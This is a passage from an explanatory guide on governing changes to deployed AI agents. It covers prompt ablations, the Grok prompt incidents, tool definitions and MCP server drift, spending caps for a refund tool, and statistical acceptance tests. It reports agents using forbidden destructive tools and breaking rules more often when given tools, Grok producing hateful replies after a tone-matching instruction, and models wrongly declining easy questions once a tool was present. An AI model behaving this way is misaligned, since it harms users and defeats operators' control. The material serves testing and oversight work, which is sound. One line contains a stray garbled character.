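Removing software components one at a time can also miss their joint effect. In *NoeVera* (2026), removing any single component of an AI research system lowered its overall score of 0.80 by at most 0.03, while replacing all the code that coordinates the components lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. Sometimes, though, a prompt contains little that matters. *CuriousTogether* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, found only small differences on most tasks after removing parts of the prompt. The largest drop was on a test of ethical judgement.

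Testing every pair of prompt lines is rarely practical. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), written by an outsider, counts 169 lines in the September 2025 version of Claude Code's prompt. Removing each line on its own takes 169 test runs, while removing every possible pair takes 169 × 168/2 = 14,196. A team can avoid most of these runs by removing lines in groups, such as all those about length or all those added since the last baseline, and then splitting any group whose removal changes the results.

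Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, published in July 2026, reports that the company has since cut more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that many of the lines had become unnecessary for programming, though the length limit had also passed Anthropic's tests before further tests revealed a problem. After interviewing the Claude Code team, Willison noted that lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' work worse. A line that helped one model may therefore harm its successor, so a company that changes models has to test its old prompt again even if nobody has edited it.

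### How much wording matters

Many researchers have measured how rewording a prompt without changing its meaning affects a model's performance, though the most striking figures are old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, which scored only 9 per cent with the worst one. It also describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed which models scored highest. According to *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), paraphrasing usually affects scores more than changing punctuation or capital letters does.

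Newer experiments give mixed results. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried five paraphrases of a system prompt on a small model trained for mathematics, and the model's accuracy changed only modestly. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical data on borderline genes and asked for a ranked top 20, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models the two lists were nearly the same, and for others they had very few genes in common.

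The mathematics problems have definite answers, while choosing among borderline genes requires close judgement. This fits Usama and Qadir's finding that a fine-tune mostly overturns decisions that were already near-ties, and a small change of wording may do the same. If so, request A should most affect doubtful cases, such as whether a complaint is serious enough to hand to staff. But two experiments on different models are weak evidence for such a rule, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes the mechanism behind these effects as poorly understood.

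In the gene experiment, each prompt often gave very stable lists when the researchers repeated it, even where the two prompts' lists differed. Repeating one prompt shows how much its results vary by chance, but a team has to test several wordings to learn how much the results depend on the exact wording. This may also help the team choose a prompt, because *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found across 132,000 prompt variations that prompts with higher average performance were also more robust to changes of style.

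### The two Grok incidents

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including ones about a picture of a dog and a baseball player's results. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit bypassed the company's existing code review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub.

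It was at least the second such edit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in February xAI blamed an employee for a prompt change that kept Musk and Donald Trump from being named as sources of misinformation. An xAI engineer said at the time that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Even careful review gives little protection if staff can skip it.

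The May edit may also have affected a subject it didn't mention. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". That wording comes from Grok's own description of its prompt, which is not a reliable source. But the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a congressional letter published by US Senator Hickenlooper's office, says xAI also attributed the comment to the unauthorised edit.

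The second incident began late on 7 July 2025 and involved no new prompt text. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a code update elsewhere in the system had brought deprecated instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

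To find the cause, xAI ran ablations on the instructions and identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. A reviewer might well have questioned the line about offence, but the other two are ordinary style advice. xAI said that in a thread full of hate speech, the instruction to match the tone led Grok to go along with the earlier posts when it should have refused. xAI didn't publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders can't tell whether one line would have been enough or all three were needed.

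Knight Capital's 2012 failure was similar, since new code reactivated an old function. A review of the prompt file would have missed the July fault, because the change was in the code that assembled the prompt. To catch it, a company has to compare the complete text the model receives with the approved text. The system can hash the standing instructions each time it assembles them, leaving out parts that vary, such as the date, and raise an alarm if the hash doesn't match that of the approved version.

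Removing the instructions didn't remove all their effects. A week later, people who asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found jokes about the incident, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). In a related fault, Grok searched for what Musk or xAI had said when people asked for its opinion on a topic. xAI dealt with both faults by editing the prompt again.

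In their letter after the July incident, members of Congress asked xAI what checks it had actually introduced after May and whether its evaluations had given any warning before either update. The checks xAI promised in May were mainly meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, so they might not have prevented the July fault even if they had worked perfectly.

### What published prompts show

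xAI published the July repairs on GitHub, so anyone could read exactly which lines had changed. Publication also lets outsiders find instructions that a company might not have thought to announce. In January 2026 Grok was producing sexualised images, and Ars Technica looked up its published safety rules. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (2026) reports that the rules prohibited help with sexual material involving children but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The file had last changed two months earlier.

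The published prompt for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit of mentioning such creatures to training that had rewarded it. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added the line to suppress the habit in Codex. The line makes sense only with that model's weights, and someone will have to remember to remove it when it's no longer needed.

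Published prompts are useful only if they match the ones in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July incident, never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to publish each one automatically when it went live. Automatic publishing might still not have exposed the July fault if it had copied the prompt file instead of the assembled text.

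A published file may also come without a record of earlier changes. xAI released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, in July 2026, and Willison found the system prompt in it. The company had uploaded everything in a single step, so outsiders could not see how the prompt had changed.

Companies often publish system prompts for only some of their products. Anthropic's *System Prompts* gives dated prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps going back to July 2024. For models with several entries, bold type marks the differences. The list doesn't apply to the API or include Claude Code, so it would not have revealed the April 2026 length limit. People who want to track Claude Code's prompt have had to piece it together from the parts visible while the program runs.

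The system prompt is also only one item in the baseline. In April 2025, tests showed that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder took this as a sign that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. Changes in the posts that Grok retrieves could also explain it. A reader who has only the prompt can't tell which explanation is correct.

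### What request A must contain

The invented retailer's form for request A should show a diff of the complete text that the agent receives, with hashes of the old and new versions. It should also list everything else that limits reply length, including any other lines about brevity and the 400-token cap in the settings. If the team also wants to lower that cap or the reasoning effort, the form should list each as a separate change so that testers can try them separately and together.

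The team needs a measurable purpose, such as fewer complaints about length with no rise in the number of customers who have to ask again. "Shorter replies" is a poor purpose because the agent could achieve it and leave customers worse off. The form should also name what has to stay the same, which for this agent includes safety warnings, allergy information, the request for an order number and the decision to hand a customer to staff. An exception such as "unless safety information needs more space" is worth including, but the team should test it like any other wording. Anthropic's length limit still caused a drop even though it made an exception for tasks that needed more detail.

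It is hard to limit a prompt edit's declared scope to certain chats, since every chat includes the edited line. The team can instead define the scope by type of effect, so that reply length may change in any chat but the listed decisions should stay the same. To test this, it can cut off past chats just before one of the agent's replies and generate that reply once with the new prompt and, as for request B, twice with the old one. This test doesn't cover later turns, because a real customer might have responded differently to a shorter answer. Staff should therefore also play customers in some complete conversations, including long ones and some resumed after a break, since Claude Code's deletion bug appeared only in resumed sessions.

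The form should report results for at least two other wordings of the line. It should also include two ablations, one removing only the new line and one removing it along with the other lines about brevity. These runs take little compute for a two-page prompt.

Test results apply only to the model that produced them. The support team will have tested its line with the retailer's current fine-tune, LoRA file 4, but request B would replace that file in the same week. The form should name the model and fine-tune used, and require new tests when either changes. If the board wants to approve both requests, someone has to test the new line with the new fine-tune before the two go live together.

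The form should name an approver who didn't write the new line. It should also name the person who will install it, because approval means little if others can edit the live prompt. For rollback, the form should include the hash of prompt version 17 and explain how staff will find any notes the agent wrote to customers' memories while the new line was in use.

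## New tools and wider permissions

Request C, the invented retailer's refund tool, makes two changes. It gives the agent the power to pay out money, and it adds the tool's description to the model's input in every conversation, including the many unrelated to refunds. The retailer can set exact limits on the agent's power to pay, but it can only measure the effects of the added description.

### From description to result

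A tool's definition has a name, a prose description and a schema that lists the inputs the tool accepts and the form each must take. The refund tool might be named "issue_refund", with the description "Refunds all or part of an order to the customer's card" and two inputs, an order number and an amount in pounds. The agent's software places this definition in the model's input with the system prompt. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains that the code editor's AI assistant historically loaded every tool's full definition on every request.

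When the model calls the tool, it fills in the inputs, such as order 48213 and £18, and the software checks them against the schema before running the tool. After reading the result, the model answers the customer or makes another call. Each result can affect later choices, so a customer's note in an order record may influence whether the model refunds the order.

A tool's schema leaves out a lot about how to use the tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a date field that doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In the company's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72 to 90 per cent.

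### What ordinary engineering can check

Once the model has produced a call, ordinary software controls can limit what the call does. The refund tool can look up what the customer paid and refuse to refund more than that. It can also refuse a second refund for the same item, or any refund on an order more than 30 days old. A programmer can test each rule with fixed inputs, and the rules hold whatever the model writes. The payments team can give the tool a key that can refund cards but not charge them, run it in a sandbox that cuts it off from everything it doesn't need, set spending limits, and log every call.

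None of this determines when the model will call the tool, what amount it will ask for or how it will combine the tool with others. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks with real tools, and counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded in all three attempts. The models solved 39 per cent of tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23 per cent of those that needed three or four, and 13 per cent of those that needed five or more. About half of the failures came from gathering only part of the required information, and about a third from never reaching a required tool. The scoring was strict, because a model also failed if it took a different route from the recorded solution.

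An agent with nine tools has 36 pairs of tools, and a tenth tool adds nine more. The sequence also matters, since looking up an order and then refunding it is different from refunding it first, so the nine new pairs make 18 new two-step sequences. The retailer's agent has only the order-lookup tool so far, so request C adds a single pair. That pair is important because if the agent picks the wrong order from the lookup, it will now refund it.

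### The effect of a tool the model doesn't need

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model a tool can change its answers to questions that don't require it. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and put them to six models, first without a tool and then with one that was related to the subject but couldn't help. For example, they asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather and supplied a tool that looked up the current weather in a given place. The models answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5 per cent with it. The table gives the percentages for each model.

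| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

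With the tool available, Flash-Lite lost about three quarters of its correct answers, even though it called the tool in fewer than 8 per cent of cases. It had correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but once the tool was available it replied that it could only provide weather information. The retailer's agent might similarly tell a customer with a nut allergy that it only deals with orders and refunds.

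The added instruction told the models that tools are optional and don't limit which questions they may answer. It restored most of the lost answers, but it also reduced how often GPT-OSS called the tool when a question required it, from 94.4 to 72.4 per cent. A successful tool call earlier in the conversation restored 410 of the 1,056 lost answers, but the models then got 232 others wrong.

Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition, and a Gemini model graded the answers. All six models date from before 2026, and two of them hardly changed between conditions, so the retailer's model may not have the problem. The team can check just by running the same past chats with and without the tool.

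Tools may also make a model less likely to follow its rules. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same prompts and rules with and without tools. Neither broke a rule as a text-only chatbot, but with tools their violation rates reached as much as 85 per cent. Part of the difference may be that a chatbot has fewer ways to break a rule about actions. Kamiński and colleagues found a much lower rate. Their agents used a forbidden, destructive tool 75 times in 8,496 runs, or 0.9 per cent, when a safe tool was also available. The tests were too different for the retailer to adopt either figure.

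### How many tools, and how they are worded

Large sets of tools can make an agent worse. GitHub found in 2025 that its Copilot assistant's success rate on benchmark tasks was 2 to 5 percentage points lower with all of its roughly 40 built-in tools than with a core set of 13. With the full set, Copilot ignored explicit instructions and called tools it didn't need. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), accuracy in choosing the right tool fell from 92.4 per cent with 15 tools to 78.2 per cent with 640.

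One remedy is to let the model search for tools instead of loading every definition at the start. In Anthropic's tests with large tool libraries, this raised the accuracy of Opus 4 from 49 to 74 per cent and of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. The newer model started higher and gained less, which suggests that stronger models handle many tools better. *InData* (2025) supports this, reporting that large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the ones a question required, while small models did worse.

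Models seem to have less trouble with similar tools than with large numbers of tools. When Kamiński and colleagues varied the share of similar tools among those on offer, the accuracy of five models barely changed. It fell by 16 to 23 points when they placed the necessary tools in a catalogue of 1,168. A second tool is therefore unlikely to confuse the retailer's agent about which one to call.

The wording of a tool's description deserves more attention because it can affect which tool a model uses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and added a sentence to one description saying that copy was the most effective and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 78.3 per cent of cases and the original in 10.5. When both descriptions were identical, it correctly used the first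 copy in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6, so the order of the tool list also belongs in the baseline.

Few companies give their agent two identical tools. The retailer cares more about whether its agent calls the refund tool at all, and the wording of the tool's description can also affect that. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the small model Phi-4 called one tool in 45, 92 or 77 per cent of episodes on graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions the tool had. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, varied only between 79 and 87 per cent.

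Replacing tools with better ones can still cause a regression. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that the company gave its automated code reviewer better-maintained search tools from another product. In offline tests, reviews cost more and caught fewer problems. The tools worked, but their instructions suited an assistant exploring a whole code base, so the reviewer read far more than it needed. GitHub rewrote the instructions so that the reviewer started from the diff and read only the relevant lines. Reviews then cost about 20 per cent less than before the switch, with no loss of quality. Similar instructions didn't bring the same gain in the product the tools came from, so instructions that work well in one agent need testing again in another.

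### Tools that other organisations run

Many agents use tools written by outsiders. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to them. A program called an MCP server provides the tools. The agent's software, called the client, fetches the tools' definitions from the server and passes them to the model. Some servers are packages that a company installs on its own machines, while others run on the supplier's machines.

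The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires the user's consent before the agent's software invokes any tool. It also warns against trusting a tool's description of its behaviour unless the description comes from a trusted server. But the draft of the next specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so a user's consent may remain in effect after the tool they approved is no longer on the list.

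Such changes are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had changed silently, for example with a new description under the same name, and 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host. Many of these changes were presumably harmless. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't be used to tell whether the tools themselves changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared tools across the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had later modified or dropped 54.6 per cent of the original ones.

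Liu and colleagues also measured how updates affect an agent's work. They had an AI model alter the tools of 123 servers over five rounds, imitating real updates, and tested 12 models on 201 tasks, scoring them out of 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. On average, adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points, rewording a tool's description by 0.81 and removing a tool by 0.13. In one task, an agent had found every morning train from Beijing to Shanghai by searching on the city names. After an update, the search tool's description mentioned that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains.

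These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because Liu and colleagues selected tasks that agents could solve with the original tools. When they ran 86 tasks on real, older versions of the servers, scores also fell, by 4 to 12 per cent. Some of the loss may therefore come from running a task on a different version from the one it was written for, whether older or newer.

An update can also widen what a tool may do. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server whose tool runs commands on a computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a compatibility test would have passed, but a company's rules about safe commands might have assumed one particular shell. Ameur and colleagues studied 604 releases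 of 39 server packages and found 580 changes to tools' input schemas that kept all old calls valid. At least 76 of them added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs, though most of these came from two packages.

They also checked eight clients and related products. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again when a tool's schema widened. Visual Studio Code, for instance, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the schema changes.

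Companies have three main defences. They can pin a tool's version, as they can a model's, and install a newer release only after review. They can require signed definitions, which let the client confirm who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. They can also require re-approval after a change, so that the client compares the current definition with the approved one and blocks the tool if they differ. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a scheme that combines signatures with permanent version identifiers and requires new authorisation for any functional change.

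Re-approval can take a lot of work. For the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, requesting approval after every change to a tool's definition would have meant 2,004 requests. Limiting requests to changes in the input schema would have meant 1,197. Their own rule requires approval only when the new schema may allow something the old one didn't, which reduced the number to 645. But the rule doesn't cover changes to descriptions, which can alter when a model calls a tool. A company that uses it to control permissions should still rerun its behaviour tests whenever a description changes.

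All of these checks can miss a change in what the tool does. If a server runs on the supplier's machines, its code can change while the definition stays the same, and in the tests by Ameur and colleagues, no rule detected such a change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) is about the same mismatch between a tool's description and its code. A signature doesn't make a tool safe, and pinning a version also keeps its faults. The retailer can reduce this risk by writing and hosting its own refund tool, although its payment company could still change the service that the tool calls.

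### Three versions of the refund tool

The payments team could build the refund tool in three ways. All the figures here are invented. The retailer has 2,000 chats a day and 45,000 orders recent enough to refund, worth £60 each on average.

| Version | What the agent can do without staff | Most it could wrongly pay out in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Prepare a refund for staff to approve | Nothing, unless staff approve a wrong draft |
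| Capped | Refund up to £20 per order and £500 a day in total | £500 |
| Uncapped | Refund any order in full | £2.7 million, the value of all refundable orders |

Suppose the agent wrongly refunds 0.9 per cent of chats, borrowing the rate at which Kamiński and colleagues' agents used forbidden tools. That makes 18 wrong refunds a day, which cost £1,080 without a cap and at most £360 with one. Now suppose a new system prompt raises the rate to 30 per cent, or 600 wrong refunds a day. The uncapped tool loses £36,000. With the capped tool, if N is the number of refunds, c the limit on each and D the daily limit,

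daily loss ≤ min(N × c, D)

which here is the smaller of £12,000 and £500. The loss can't exceed £500 however badly the agent behaves, so the retailer doesn't need to predict the agent's behaviour to know the most it could lose in a day. The price is that the tool might stop after 25 refunds, and staff would have to handle the rest.

Many small permitted actions can still add up to a large loss. Without the daily limit, the £20 cap would have allowed a loss of £12,000. If the cap applied to each call instead of each order, the agent could pay out £90 on one order in five refunds of £18. Customers may also tell their friends if they learn that a complaint reliably brings £20. Limits per order, per customer and per day deal with much of this, but even £500 a day comes to £182,500 a year if nobody reads the log. If the agent later gains a tool that issues vouchers, the retailer will need a joint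 limit for both tools. Spending limits also don't help customers when the agent wrongly refuses them a refund.

The draft-only version relies on staff to catch mistakes. Someone who has approved 99 correct drafts will probably read the hundredth less carefully. Ameur and colleagues worry that even their reduced number of requests would lead people to approve automatically.

Limits can also hide a problem. Yu found large gaps between the violations that agents attempted and those that went through, so a system can look safe only because its software keeps blocking the model. The retailer should log the refunds its software blocks as well as those that go through. A rise in blocked refunds from five a day to a hundred would show that the agent's behaviour had changed, even if losses stayed the same.

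The capped version is easier to justify than the uncapped one because its worst case depends on code that the payments team can test. But all three versions add a description to the model's input, so even a version with a low cap still needs the behaviour tests.

### What request C must contain

The form should give the version of the tool's code, the complete definition with its hash, and the tool's position in the list. It should also state what the payment key permits, every spending limit, and where the software enforces each limit. The limits belong in the payment code because the agent might not follow a prompt telling it to stay below £20.

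The team should test the code with fixed inputs, including repeated calls and orders just over the age limit. It should then run several kinds of chat through the whole agent:

- chats that should end in a refund
- chats that mention refunds but shouldn't lead to one, such as a question about the returns policy
- chats about other subjects, with and without the tool, to see whether decisions on allergies or faulty heaters change
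- chats that need both tools, including some where the customer has two similar orders or the lookup fails

The team should repeat these runs with at least two other wordings of the description. It also needs to repeat them if the retailer approves request A or B, since both affect whether the agent uses the tool.

For rollback, the form should explain how to cancel the payment key and remove the tool's definition from the model's input. Cancelling the key stops payments at once, but if the definition stays, the agent may keep promising refunds that fail. The form should also name someone to review the log and decide which payments the retailer will try to recover.

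## Acceptance tests when behaviour is statistical

The tests for requests A, B and C all involve running many chats, some of them several times. The invented retailer still has to decide how many chats are enough and which results count as a pass. Conventional software usually has to pass every test, but that rule doesn't suit an agent that leaves out a safety warning in 2 per cent of runs. The same agent will probably pass if testers run the chat once and almost certainly fail if they run it 500 times.

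A statistical acceptance test uses three numbers. The tolerated failure rate, ε, is the highest the company will accept. The error probability, α, is the highest acceptable chance of passing a version that fails more often than ε. The sample size, n, follows from the other two.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a version fails in a share ε of chats. It gets through one chat without failing with probability 1 − ε, and through n independent chats with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below α, testers need

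n = ln(α)/ln(1 − ε)

chats, rounded up, with no failure in any of them. For a 2 per cent limit and an α of 5 per cent, usually called 95 per cent confidence, this zero-failure rule gives 149 chats. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 it gives 29,956, or about 30,000.

Teams often cannot collect the larger number of cases for the failures that matter most. The retailer has 2,000 chats a day, so if 1 per cent of them concern allergies, collecting 30,000 allergy chats would take about four years. The team can write artificial ones, but customers may phrase their questions differently. Where a failure could injure someone, it is safer to have ordinary code add the warning than to rely on a test of the model.

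The zero-failure rule also rejects many good versions. A version that fails in 1 per cent of chats, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 149 chats without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the required sample to 236 chats and that version's chance of passing to 32 per cent. A company that wants good versions to pass reliably needs much larger samples than the rule requires.

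"95 per cent confidence" doesn't mean that a version which passed has a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable. Suppose a team submits 100 versions, of which 90 fail just over 2 per cent of the time and 10 never fail. About four of the 90 will pass by luck, along with all 10 good ones, so nearly a third of the versions that pass will be over the 2 per cent limit.

### Telling 80 per cent from 77 per cent

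Many requests need a comparison between two versions, not a fixed limit. Suppose the old version resolves 80 per cent of complaints and the new one 77 per cent. A drop of about this size was what led Anthropic to withdraw its length limit in April 2026. Testers who want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop (the test's power), with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, need

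n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials of each version. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. With success rates p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, n is 7.85 × 0.3371/0.0009, or about 2,940.

Running both versions on the same chats can reduce this considerably. Let d be the share of chats in which exactly one version succeeds and δ the difference between the success rates. The sample is then

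n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

If only the old version resolves 6.5 per cent of all chats and only the new version resolves another 3.5 per cent, d is 10 per cent and n falls to about 865. If the two versions' successes were unrelated, d would be 33.8 per cent and the formula would give 2,940 again.

Testing both versions on the same chats helps because some chats are easy for both and others are hard for both. It wouldn't help if every chat were equally difficult and success depended only on the random draw of tokens. Running 100 chats 30 times each is no substitute for testing more chats, because testers would learn a lot about those 100 but little about the thousands they left out.

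### A limit on change outside the scope

All these tests require someone to judge whether each answer is right. Usama and Qadir designed one that doesn't. It sets a limit, ε, on leakage and certifies updates that pass. The chance of certifying an update whose leakage is above ε is at most α.

A limit on total change would be simpler, but it would reject useful updates. Let φ be the share of all decisions that an update changes, m the share of traffic inside the declared scope, λ_in the share of decisions it changes there, and λ the leakage. Then

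φ = m·λ_in + (1 − m)·λ

Suppose 15 per cent of the retailer's chats concern returns and request B changes the decision in 40 per cent of them, as intended. Total change, φ, is then 6 per cent even with no leakage, so a perfect update would fail a 2 per cent limit on φ. It would pass a 10 per cent limit, but so would an update that left returns decisions alone but changed about 11.8 per cent of decisions in other chats. The certificate avoids both errors by limiting only leakage, λ.

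To measure λ, testers run the old and new versions on the same chats outside the update's scope and record a 1 when the decisions differ and a 0 otherwise. This needs no answer key, so testers can use unlabelled customer traffic. The certificate doesn't show whether the update works inside its scope, so the retailer still needs labelled tests for that.

### Watching the results come in

Testers usually check results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good. This invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, whose stated error probability holds only if the results are checked once. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly 2 per cent, which a valid test should pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. A standard bound passed 33 per cent of them when recalculated after every five samples, up to 20,000, but only 4.4 per cent when calculated once at the end.

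Their main method stays valid however often testers look. For any possible leakage rate p, it computes

M(p) = (probability of the results, averaged over all leakage rates)/(probability of the results if the rate is p)

If p is the true rate, M(p) behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, such a gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, no matter how long the game lasts. Testers can therefore rule out p as soon as M(p) reaches 20. Once they have ruled out every rate above 2 per cent, the update passes. If the first t decisions all stay the same,

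M(p) = 1/[(t + 1)(1 − p)ᵗ]

which first reaches 20 for p = 2 per cent when t is 451.

This method, a confidence sequence, gives a valid upper bound on leakage at every moment, so the company can choose its limit later. A company that fixes the limit in advance can use a one-sided test that needs fewer samples because it in effect bets only on rates below the limit. If the test puts half its stake on zero leakage and spreads the rest over nine rates between zero and 2 per cent, an update that changes nothing outside its scope passes after 172 samples. Usama and Qadir also proved that no valid test can reliably pass such an update with fewer than about 149 samples, which is also the number the zero-failure rule gives.

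Updates that do leak take longer to pass. The table gives the median number of samples in the simulation for a 2 per cent limit. The simulation checked only every five samples, so the figures in the first row are slightly above 451 and 172.

| True leakage | Confidence sequence | One-sided test | Ordinary bound, rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 455 | 175 | 150 |
| 0.5 per cent | 910 | 385 | 240 |
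| 1 per cent | 2,340 | 1,070 | 390 |
| 1.5 per cent | 10,350 | 5,310 | 1,030 |
| 2 per cent: share wrongly passed | 0.05 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 33 per cent |

The ordinary bound looks cheap in every row, which is probably why people use it this way.

### When the unchanged model fails

An unaltered model can fail these tests when testers compare it with itself. Serving software processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects how the chip rounds its sums. This is why some decisions changed when Usama and Qadir reran the original models, 0.71 per cent for Qwen and 0.95 per cent for Llama. This share, which they call the self-disagreement floor, ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent across their six models. At 0.71 per cent, the chance of 149 matching decisions in a row is 35 per cent, so the zero-failure rule would reject the unaltered Qwen about two times in three. Testers therefore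 cannot set the limit on changed decisions much below 1 per cent.

Nearly all of these changes occur in near-ties. Usama and Qadir也 counted only decisions where the old model clearly preferred one option, which kept more than nine tenths of the questions. The floor fell to 0.04 per cent for Qwen and 0.01 per cent for Llama. The medical update's leakage fell much less, from 9.9 to 8.6 per cent in Qwen and from 15.9 to 13.0 per cent in Llama. A company that excludes near-ties can therefore set a stricter limit and still see most of the effect of that kind of update. Using serving software whose results don't depend on how it groups requests would remove the cause of the floor.

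The floor is higher for longer outputs. Regrouping changed 4.0 to 6.8 per cent of final answers when the models worked through maths problems step by step, and a much larger share of their replies in open-ended chat. Acceptance tests work better when a written answer contains a definite choice. Five of six anchored updates (those trained to stay close to the old model's decisions) passed a 5 per cent limit on written multiple-choice answers after 350 to 1,575 samples.

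These experiments always used the most probable token. The retailer's agent samples at a temperature of 0.3, which will raise the floor further. Request B calls for two runs of the old version. If those runs differ on whether to hand the customer to staff in 1.5 per cent of chats, even a perfect update would need thousands of samples to pass a 2 per cent limit. A 5 per cent limit would be more realistic for that decision.

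### Fifty small allowances

Each update can pass its own test while the system moves a long way from the version that the board first approved. Suppose a company makes T updates, and let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on be the share of all traffic that each one changes outside its own scope. The share of traffic that lies outside every declared scope and now gets a different decision from the original is at most

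ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

With an allowance of 2 per cent per update, this limit reaches 100 per cent after 50 updates and is uninformative from then on. A team that changes its system prompt every week would reach that point within a year. With an allowance of 5 per cent, the limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 updates.

The sum describes the worst case, in which every update changes different decisions and none reverses an earlier change. Real updates often overturn some of the same decisions. After four anchored updates in a row, the certified sum for Qwen was 12.0 per cent, but a direct comparison of the final model with the original gave a certified limit of 5.2 per cent. The company should therefore keep the original baseline and test each new version against both the baseline and the current version.

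The chance of a wrong pass also adds up over successive updates. A company can limit the total to 5 per cent, however many updates it makes, by giving update number t an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²t²). That is 3 per cent for the first update and 0.0012 per cent for the fiftieth. This requires moderately more testing: under the zero-failure rule, the fiftieth update would need 561 clean samples instead of 149. But each test needs fresh traffic. Once a team has used a set of chats to decide what to release, every later version depends partly on those chats, so the calculation doesn't hold if the team reuses them without a further correction.

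### Paying only for disagreements

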